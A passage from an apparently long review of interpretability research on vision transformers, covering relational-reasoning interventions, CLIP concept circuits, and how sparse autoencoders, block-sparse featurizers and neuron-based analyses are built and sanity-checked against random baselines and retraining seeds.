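Attention patterns only suggest an algorithm, so Lepori and colleagues tested it by intervention. They searched the early layers for separate sets of directions that represent shape and colour. Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue square. If they replace the blue square's colour values with those from a red object in another picture, the network should answer "same". Swaps in the early layers usually produced that answer, but from layer 5 onwards they worked no better than chance, which suggests that the network had finished processing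 the separate objects by then.

They also gave both objects the same colour that the network had never encountered, made by adding the vectors of two real colours. The network's answer usually changed to "same". Blends of real colours worked less well, and random vectors didn't work at all. The comparison is therefore more general than a list of memorised pairs, but it isn't fully abstract.

The clearest result is about the harder task's intermediate judgement of whether one pair matches. A linear probe could read this judgement from the objects' tokens from about layer 5 to the end of the network, but adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair reliably changed the final answer only at layer 5. As a control, adding the direction for the relation the pair already had changed little. After layer 5, the judgement is still present in those tokens but the network no longer uses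 it there, possibly because the computation has moved to background tokens that act as registers.

Lepori and colleagues also trained ViTs from scratch, and these failed the harder task completely, with 50.1% accuracy. Adding a training objective that separated shape from colour raised accuracy only to 54.4%, and adding one that encouraged the sequence of attention stages left it at 50.1%. With both objectives, accuracy was 94.1%, and 77.4% on unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

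This finding comes closer than any other here to establishing a causal role. The experiments show what the network represents, when it uses that representation and what the next step does with it. They don't show which heads or feed-forward blocks make the comparison, and the evidence comes from networks fine-tuned for the task on very simple pictures.

### From a picture of fire to "angry"

An abstract word such as "angry" has no single appearance, yet CLIP can match it to an icon of a burning face. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* tests whether CLIP makes this match through concrete intermediate features such as "fire" and "face". The study uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the output of a feed-forward block, and traces which transcoder features contribute to the final score. GPT-5-nano listed what each icon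 contains, and the researchers named each feature after the listed items that best matched its activity.

In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes were the most common at every depth, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew in later layers. CLIP processed icons containing written words through a distinct route, from simple visual features to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learns without captions.

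The researchers then added noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution. At one of the stronger noise levels, the probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold. CLIP clearly uses these features, because the same noise on random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

It is harder to say whether the model uses these features because they represent fire. The naming procedure allowed only items that were in the icon, so the names were bound to look somewhat relevant. As a partial check, human judges found a specific relation between feature and target word in 74.6% of the links they could classify, compared with 22.9% when the researchers mismatched the words. A more direct test of the features' causal role would be to insert the "fire" features into an icon of a calm face and see whether the "angry" score rises.

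An intermediate concept's importance in the circuit was barely correlated (about 0.07) with how strongly it was associated with the target word in the training captions. This might mean that CLIP's visual associations go beyond those in its captions, but errors in naming the features would also weaken the correlation.

### How these parts develop

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small ViT for 300 passes over ImageNet. To follow its features, they fitted sparse autoencoders to the class token at each layer and at many points in training, and treated two features as related if they ranked the test images similarly. When a feature changed layers, it usually became detectable at an earlier layer, in some cases by an average of about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of features moved deeper. Most of the movement took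 place early in training, and the deeper layers settled first.

Features also became more specialised. After the first pass, 70 of 825 active features (8%) responded mainly to one class. The share rose to 27% after 100 passes and 33% (461 of 1,406) at the end. A feature that seems to vanish may still be there if the autoencoder failed to find it. The study also doesn't test whether the network uses any of the features.

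Murphy trained a small ViT with a penalty on communication between patches. Every attention head had to pass its output through a noisy channel, and the training penalised the amount of information sent. As the penalty fell, accuracy rose steadily from the level of independent patches almost to that of an ordinary ViT. Without attention, the patches of a single image often predicted more than 50 different classes between them, and this number fell as communication increased.

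Under the heaviest penalty, only one of the 36 heads still passed on any information, and its output seemed to indicate that a patch is part of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch elsewhere in the image. The head's output moved further in the same direction with 4, 16 and then 64 copies, while a comparison head in another network showed no such trend. Networks trained from two other random starts also had a head that seemed to respond to repetition.

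The pasting experiment shows what the head responds to. The signal survived such a heavy penalty that the network probably benefits from it, but this doesn't show how the signal changes the class scores. A network with a lighter penalty and 14 active heads had a weaker version of the same signal in a middle layer, so the signal may also exist in ordinary ViTs. Most of that network's other heads had no clear counterpart in the simpler networks.

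## Should the network be divided into neurons, directions or larger units?

The network's designers chose to divide it into attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but a single head or block can do several jobs. To describe a computation in terms of visual features such as stripes and outlines, researchers need smaller units that each have a single meaning. The neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are the obvious candidates. A ViT-B/16 has 36,864 of them, and the network computes a value for each one directly.

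### Why researchers doubted single neurons

Doubts about dividing networks into neurons began with polysemantic neurons, such as the one Olah and colleagues described in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. In a study of a language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative, and has to represent three properties:

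$$\text{stripes} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{grass} = (-0.6,\,0.8), \qquad \text{water} = (-0.6,\,-0.8)$$

A value of −0.6 in the first neuron could mean grass or water, so that neuron is polysemantic. But the three directions are easy to tell apart if only one property is present. Stripes at strength 2 give the vector (2, 0). Its dot product is 2 with the stripes direction and −1.2 with each of the others, so ignoring negative values leaves only stripes. Mistakes become likely only when several properties are present together. In 768 dimensions, thousands of directions can overlap far less than these three do.

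*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv2, states the idea formally as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, with three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two directions are almost perpendicular, and only a few of the weights $z_i$ are nonzero. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of directions could meet all three conditions without meaning anything to a person.

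### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained theirs on the vectors of individual patches. An encoder turns a vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

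$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, the list had 24,576 entries, or 32 for each of the 768 dimensions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

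The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few features.

The three invented directions can serve as a tiny SAE. Let them be both the columns of the decoder and the rows of the encoder, with biases of zero and $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Patch | $x$ | Before ReLU | $f$ | $\hat{x}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
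| Stripes at 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1.2, −1.2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.20 |
| Stripes at 2, grass at 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.2, −1.48) | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.78 |

The first reconstruction is perfect. In the second, the encoder misses the grass and underestimates the stripes because the directions overlap. The correct list, (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of only 0.30, but this encoder makes a single pass and cannot weigh one feature against another. Training would reduce such errors, though in practice some always remain.

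The penalty also distorts the activations a little. In the first patch, an activation of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss than the true value of 2. Some newer SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest activations for each vector. A variant called BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more features than a plain one.

### Testing features by editing them

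Stevens and colleagues wanted features they could manipulate as well as look at. They encode a patch's vector, change one entry of $f$, decode the result, and add back the part of the original vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without that part, the model's output would change even if no feature were edited. They then compare the output before and after the change.

Such edits can still leave part of a feature in place, as the small example shows. Setting "stripes" to zero in the second patch and adding back the error of (0, 0.8) gives (0, 0.8), whereas a patch with grass alone would be (−0.6, 0.8). The edit leaves 0.6 of the stripes behind because the SAE underestimated them. A small effect on the output might therefore mean that the feature matters little, or that the edit removed only part of it.

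On real images, Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species as expected. In a task where the model labels every region of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the rest of the scene. Unlike pictures of the features' strongest activations, these edits are evidence that the features affect the output.

Stevens and colleagues also used SAEs to compare CLIP with DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. When they looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, the best candidate responded most strongly to lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This is plausible, but they compared the models by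 inspecting chosen examples by hand, and a feature missing from one SAE's dictionary could still exist in DINOv2 as a combination of other features.

### How many features, and how pure?

Joseph and colleagues found that an SAE needed more than 500 active features for each patch of a CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 for each token of GPT-2 Small, to reach a similar quality of reconstruction. When they allowed only 64 or 128 active features per patch, some features were still polysemantic.

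They offer four possible reasons. Images may contain denser information than text, the class token and the patches may need different numbers of features, and training methods borrowed from language may suit images badly. Fourth, a patch covers more of its input than a word does. This ViT divides an image into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. With 500 active features per patch, an image has about 25,000 feature activations in total, while a full GPT-2 input has between 12,000 and 76,000. These totals are similar, but a person who wants to understand one patch still has to look at 500 features.

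Joseph and colleagues also replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model ran. In some layers this lowered the model's error, most clearly for the class token late in the network. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. But if the SAE is meant to explain the original model, even an improvement is a discrepancy, because the network no longer behaves quite as it did.

Having only a few features active at once is useful only if each feature has a single meaning. Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature most strongly resemble each other, and checked it against human judgements. Similarity is measured with an image encoder, so the score depends on which encoder is used. CLIP's crash feature might score poorly because cartoons and photographs look so different, even though "crash" describes both.

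Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with a measure of how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. They trained three types of SAE on three image encoders and three datasets, and found no correlation between the two measures. The SAEs with the highest average monosemanticity (0.106) scored 0.16 on the second measure, while those that scored highest on the second measure (0.43) had a monosemanticity of 0.001. Good reconstruction did not guarantee a high score on either measure.

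However, some of these SAEs were barely sparse. In the standard type, about half of all features were active at once, compared with less than 1% in a type that picks features one by one. The monosemanticity scores were also far below the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 that Pach and colleagues had found with vectors for whole images. The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single score, but weaker evidence about how interpretable a well-tuned vision SAE can be. It also does not address whether the features outperform random baselines and reappear after retraining.

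### Local and global features in CLIP

A feature labelled "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to separate the two cases by comparing two overlapping crops of an image. For a ViT-B/16, they enlarged the image to 15 by 15 patches and took two 14 by 14 crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 169 patches with identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings. A feature that depends only on local content should be active on the same shared patches in both crops.

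The Contextual Dependency Score measures how far a feature's activity moves between two crops of an image. It treats each activation map as a pile of sand, calculates the average distance the sand must travel to turn one map into the other, and divides that by the diagonal of the shared grid. If a feature is active on one patch in the first crop and on a patch three columns and four rows away in the second, the distance is 5, the diagonal is $13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4$, and the score for that image is 0.27. The final score is the average over the five images that activate the feature most.

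Most features in three CLIP models scored low, and a smaller group formed separate peaks at high scores. The idea for the score came from the unusually long outlier tokens described in the previous section. In the ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the crops, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other tokens. Ro and colleagues report that low-scoring features mainly carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring features mainly carry information about the whole scene. They tested this by removing each group and measuring performance on three tasks.

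A high score is therefore good evidence that a feature depends on more than its own patch, but a low score is harder to interpret. A feature that was equally active on every patch of a snowy landscape would not move, so it would count as local even though it described the whole picture.

*Beyond Semantics* sorts features into groups but doesn't connect them. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE on CLIP's patches and another on its final image vector, and then learn a matrix $C$ that links them:

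$$z_{\text{global}} \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_{\text{local}} + b)$$

Here $\bar{z}_{\text{local}}$ pools each local feature's activity over the image. No entry of $C$ is negative and most are zero, so each global feature is linked to a few local ones. A "street" feature, for example, might be linked to features for cars, pedestrians and a crosswalk.

To test the links, they used photographs in which people had marked the parts of objects, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. They found the features that best matched 11 broad categories and their parts, and checked whether $C$ connected the right pairs. In the better of two versions, 90% of the links were correct, and the links covered 89% of the true pairs. When they instead linked features that often occur together, 83% of the links were correct and covered 63% of the true pairs.

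The matrix predicts global features well, but this doesn't establish that CLIP builds "bird" from "wing" in the same way. Benou and Riklin Raviv also retrain the local SAE to fit the matrix, so part of the agreement comes from that retraining. Since links can't be negative, the matrix can't represent a local feature that counts against a category.

### When one direction is too few

SAEs have produced large catalogues of vision features, including 6,600 annotated by hand for the residual replacement study. *Into the Rabbit Hull* extracts 32,000 from DINOv2 and examines which of them a linear classifier uses for different tasks. Classification draws on features from much of the dictionary, while segmentation relies on a compact group that responds to object edges. Depth estimation uses features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

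Some results fit poorly with the idea that separate directions each describe a patch. For many classes, one important feature is active on the object, such as a rabbit, and another is active everywhere else in the image, but only when the object is present. A heat map of the second feature would highlight the background, even though its activity depends on the rabbit. The edge features also have more similar directions than average and together occupy only a few dimensions, as if they were parts of one larger structure. Fel, Wang and colleagues then proposed that each token is a sum of blends, each made from a few typical examples.

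Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have since built a tool for finding larger units. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each feature's single activation with a short list of $b$ numbers, $z_g$, and its direction with a block of $b$ directions, $D_g$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $S$ contains only a few active blocks. In two of the three versions, these are the $k$ blocks with the longest lists $z_g$. The length $\lVert z_g \rVert$ measures how strongly the property is present, and the direction of $z_g$ records which variety of it the patch contains.

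Suppose a block with two numbers represents curves. The values (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so a curve is equally present in both, but its orientation differs by 90 degrees. An SAE, whose activations can't be negative, needs several directions spread around the circle, each active over a range of angles. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two methods and notes that such SAE features can cover the variation together, but that the SAE has no way to group them.

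Fel and colleagues tested their method on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a standard SAE recovered about 53%. Like the tests discussed earlier, this one has a planted answer, but it suits blocks because the data have exactly the structure that blocks assume.

For DINOv3, where nobody knows the true structure, they measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify which units are active. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and 10 blocks active, this takes $\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78$ bits. An SAE with the same 3,000 directions and 30 of them active needs $\log_2 \binom{3000}{30} \approx 239$ bits. Blocks will always need fewer bits for this part, but the rest of the description could outweigh that saving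 if the directions in a block rarely occurred together. In DINOv3, blocks needed fewer bits overall, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it typically used about three.

The curve example comes from InceptionV1, not a ViT. Each curve neuron, like each of Gorton's SAE features, covers only a narrow range of orientations, but a single block stayed active for every orientation and traced a closed loop as the curve turned. The loop was more complicated than a circle because 59% of the variation repeated every 360 degrees and another 18% repeated every 180 degrees. The 180-degree component would explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

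Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes a block in DINOv3 whose values change smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top, and another whose values change from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding something. The most controlled test used 12 computer-generated objects under a moving artificial sun. One block tracked the amount of light on the object and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. Fel and colleagues chose these blocks because they varied with the lighting in the same renderings, so using new scenes would be a stronger test.

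These results show what the blocks in DINOv3 contain, but not whether later computation uses them. The paper's interventions are on SDXL, an image generator, where moving within a "pretzel" block produced differently twisted pretzels. Larger units are also harder to interpret. The individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning, because rotating its axes gives an equally good description, so understanding what a block does requires studying a whole region instead of a single scale.

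### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original curve detectors and on *Structuring Sparsity*, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata attributed the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to design faults that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools for studying neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were once the architecture was updated with later improvements, keeping the same size and training data.

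If this is right, superposition doesn't explain the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the network where they first became famous. The result doesn't rule out superposition in other networks. But it suggests that how polysemantic a network's neurons appear depends partly on its architecture, so a conclusion about InceptionV1's neurons may not apply to a newer design.

Most of the other new evidence comes from language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported that neurons are also predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts they tested raised its error by 2.9%.

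inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron could be perfectly clear and the full account of one token still be too long to read.

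The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream rather than by what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

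Of these measurements, only the one on InceptionV1 concerns images, and InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Shone and Dunlap's approach would need some adapting for a ViT, because a patch has no next word to read off. In a supervised ViT, a researcher could multiply what a neuron adds by the class matrix, as Vilas and colleagues did with whole tokens. In CLIP, a researcher could compare it with text vectors. Neurons have already been clearly useful units in one case, when Jiang and colleagues used a handful of them to move a ViT's outlier tokens around the image.

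A network can also contain both interpretable neurons and larger units. Each curve neuron in InceptionV1 can be understood on its own, and looking at the whole block of neurons shows how their functions fit together. To find out which description suits a particular computation in a ViT, researchers could rotate the vector of activations in a block of neurons while keeping its length fixed. If the output changes smoothly with the angle, later layers probably use the whole range of variation. If it changes only when certain neurons cross a threshold, the individual neurons are the better place to start.

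## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders really in the network?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of features for any set of vectors, even random noise. Its features may show how the network organises information, or they may depend more on the training data, the SAE's starting weights or chance. To help separate these possibilities, researchers use a random baseline, in which they replace part of the set-up with random values, repeat the measurement and compare the scores. If the random version scores almost as well, the original score is weak evidence that the SAE found anything the network had learned.

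Baselines matter especially for SAEs because their dictionaries are so large. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show stripes, and each feature switches on at random for half of the photographs. A single feature would match the stripe labels on about 50 photographs, but the best of 10,000 would match them on about 69. A researcher who searched this dictionary for a stripe feature would find one that seemed to work fairly well.

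### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, so the settings matched the true answer. One measure was explained variance:

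$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

One measure is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The other is the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE feature, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

When all the features were equally common, TopK sparse autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to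 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features each data point can use. The other types enforce sparsity more loosely, for example across a whole batch, which leaves more room for alternative descriptions that reconstruct the data equally well. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the first task was solvable, so the other types didn't fail because information was missing.

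### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds for activation and the directions. A third let the directions change, but only while their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B, a language model:

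| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a property such as the sentiment of a text; guessing would score 0.50. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. A fourth measure is how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when that feature is active. The frozen versions scored 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

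Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their main comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In 30 comparisons across models and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times.

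The baselines also learn something. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could reflect a lot of learning. Tightening the cosine limit to 0.95 reduces this component to 0.31, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even when the directions are fixed, the encoder can learn which random directions to combine.

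This reply weakens the claim that random features are as good as learned ones, but a high score is still poor evidence that each direction is a feature of the network, because an SAE can score almost as well when its directions are severely restricted. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

They also dismiss TopK's success on artificial data as a product of the simplified set-up, because frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive on Gemma. But the Gemma scores don't measure how many true features an SAE recovers. On a second artificial benchmark, with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 features active, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other types.

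For vision, Korznikov and colleagues only compared images by eye. They showed images that activated features at several strengths, both for SAEs trained on four layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and for SAEs with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares trained SAEs with a baseline whose directions are random and fixed, using the sixth layer of DINOv2. The random SAEs left 18.5% of the variance unexplained and had 1,177 features active per token, compared with 10.5% and 552 for the trained ones. Learning the directions therefore gave a more accurate reconstruction with fewer active features, although the random SAEs still explained most of the variance.

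### Features in an untrained network

Researchers can also test SAEs on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They asked a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE, then tested how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in smaller models. The scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random input vector.

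One possible reason is that text is already sparse, because any particular word or topic is rare. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse list $z$ with new directions. A random layer can therefore preserve features that it did nothing to create. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser.

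The scores didn't capture one difference between the features. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks mostly still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

These experiments covered only language models. An untrained ViT might behave differently because two patches of grass rarely have identical pixels, whereas the same word always has the same input vector. But patches share colours and edges, and an untrained ViT might preserve enough of this for an SAE to find a "green" feature. The same test is easy to run on a ViT and would show which features depend on what the network learned.

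### Changing the random seed

If features belong to the network, two SAEs trained on it from different random starting weights (seeds) should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model, and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Small SAEs can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across seeds in SAEs with 15 features, also trained on a language model.

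*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the features of vision SAEs from two training runs. It pairs the features one to one so that their directions agree as closely as possible, then averages the cosine similarity across pairs. On DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.71 for standard ones. Fel and colleagues take an average of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the features reappear when the SAE is retrained, but the same average could also arise if every feature had a mediocre match.

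A feature that one SAE finds and another doesn't isn't necessarily noise. Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation in a two-dimensional plane of its activation space. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine similarity between a direction from one SAE and a direction from the other is 0.5, so no features appear to match, even though both SAEs describe the same plane.

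Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this in GPT-2, a language model. They trained 96 SAEs with different random seeds. Many features reappeared in nearly every other run, while a smaller group of unstable features reappeared in almost none. Together, though, the unstable features occupied a region of activation space that recurred across runs. Each also mattered less, since removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

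However, the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, so some overlap between seeds would occur by chance. The experiments were also on language models. The multi-dimensional blocks found in DINOv3 make a similar explanation plausible for ViTs, but those results don't show whether the same subspaces recur when an SAE is retrained.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues proposed a way to make vision SAEs more stable. An archetypal SAE can't place its directions anywhere it likes. Each must be a weighted average of typical activations from the network, with weights that are positive or zero and sum to one. For example, a direction could be 70% of one typical activation and 30% of another. The researchers grouped the activations from ImageNet into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres, $C$, as the typical activations. A relaxed version adds a small correction $\Lambda$:

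$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 89%. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, drawn from 20 possible ones, and checked whether each kind of object had its own SAE feature. Accuracy on a supervised ViT rose from 0.83 with TopK to 0.96. The TopK result is only slightly above the 0.80 that a feature would score if it never activated, since each object is absent from 80% of the collages on average.

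Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the stability to a simpler cause. Every archetypal run started with the same cluster centres as its directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they trained several versions on DINOv2 and measured the distance between runs, which is one minus the average cosine:

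| SAE | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. In a separate experiment on a language model, archetypal SAEs started from different directions. The distance between their runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17.

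This is strong evidence that the shared starting point accounts for most of the reported stability. Unless the runs could have found different features, their agreement doesn't suggest that the data determine the features. But the vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and the experiment with different starting points hasn't been reported for a ViT. Brzozowski and Chung also leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, so their results don't explain the improvement on the collages.

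### Removing matched features

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Li therefore tested seed stability by intervention, on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an image-text model. Li removed a feature, recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's final output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed to get $\delta'$. The removal "carries" across seeds if

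$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25$$

A second change in the same direction but half as large would only just pass. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

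These two controls were almost certain to fail. At the layer being edited, the same error equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly the features are active across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. The best possible $r$ reduces the error to $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so passing requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14. A more informative check kept each feature's direction but gave it another feature's activation pattern, and none of those pairs passed either.

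The test gives the best evidence so far that some SAE features in ViTs are more than accidents of one training run. It also shows that many others have no single equivalent in another run. A feature that passes has a repeatable effect on the output, but the test doesn't show what the feature represents or what later layers do with it.

### Birds, objects and human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested whether vision SAEs find properties that people have labelled. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the final class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2.

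For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the right images. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of activations that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled images found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

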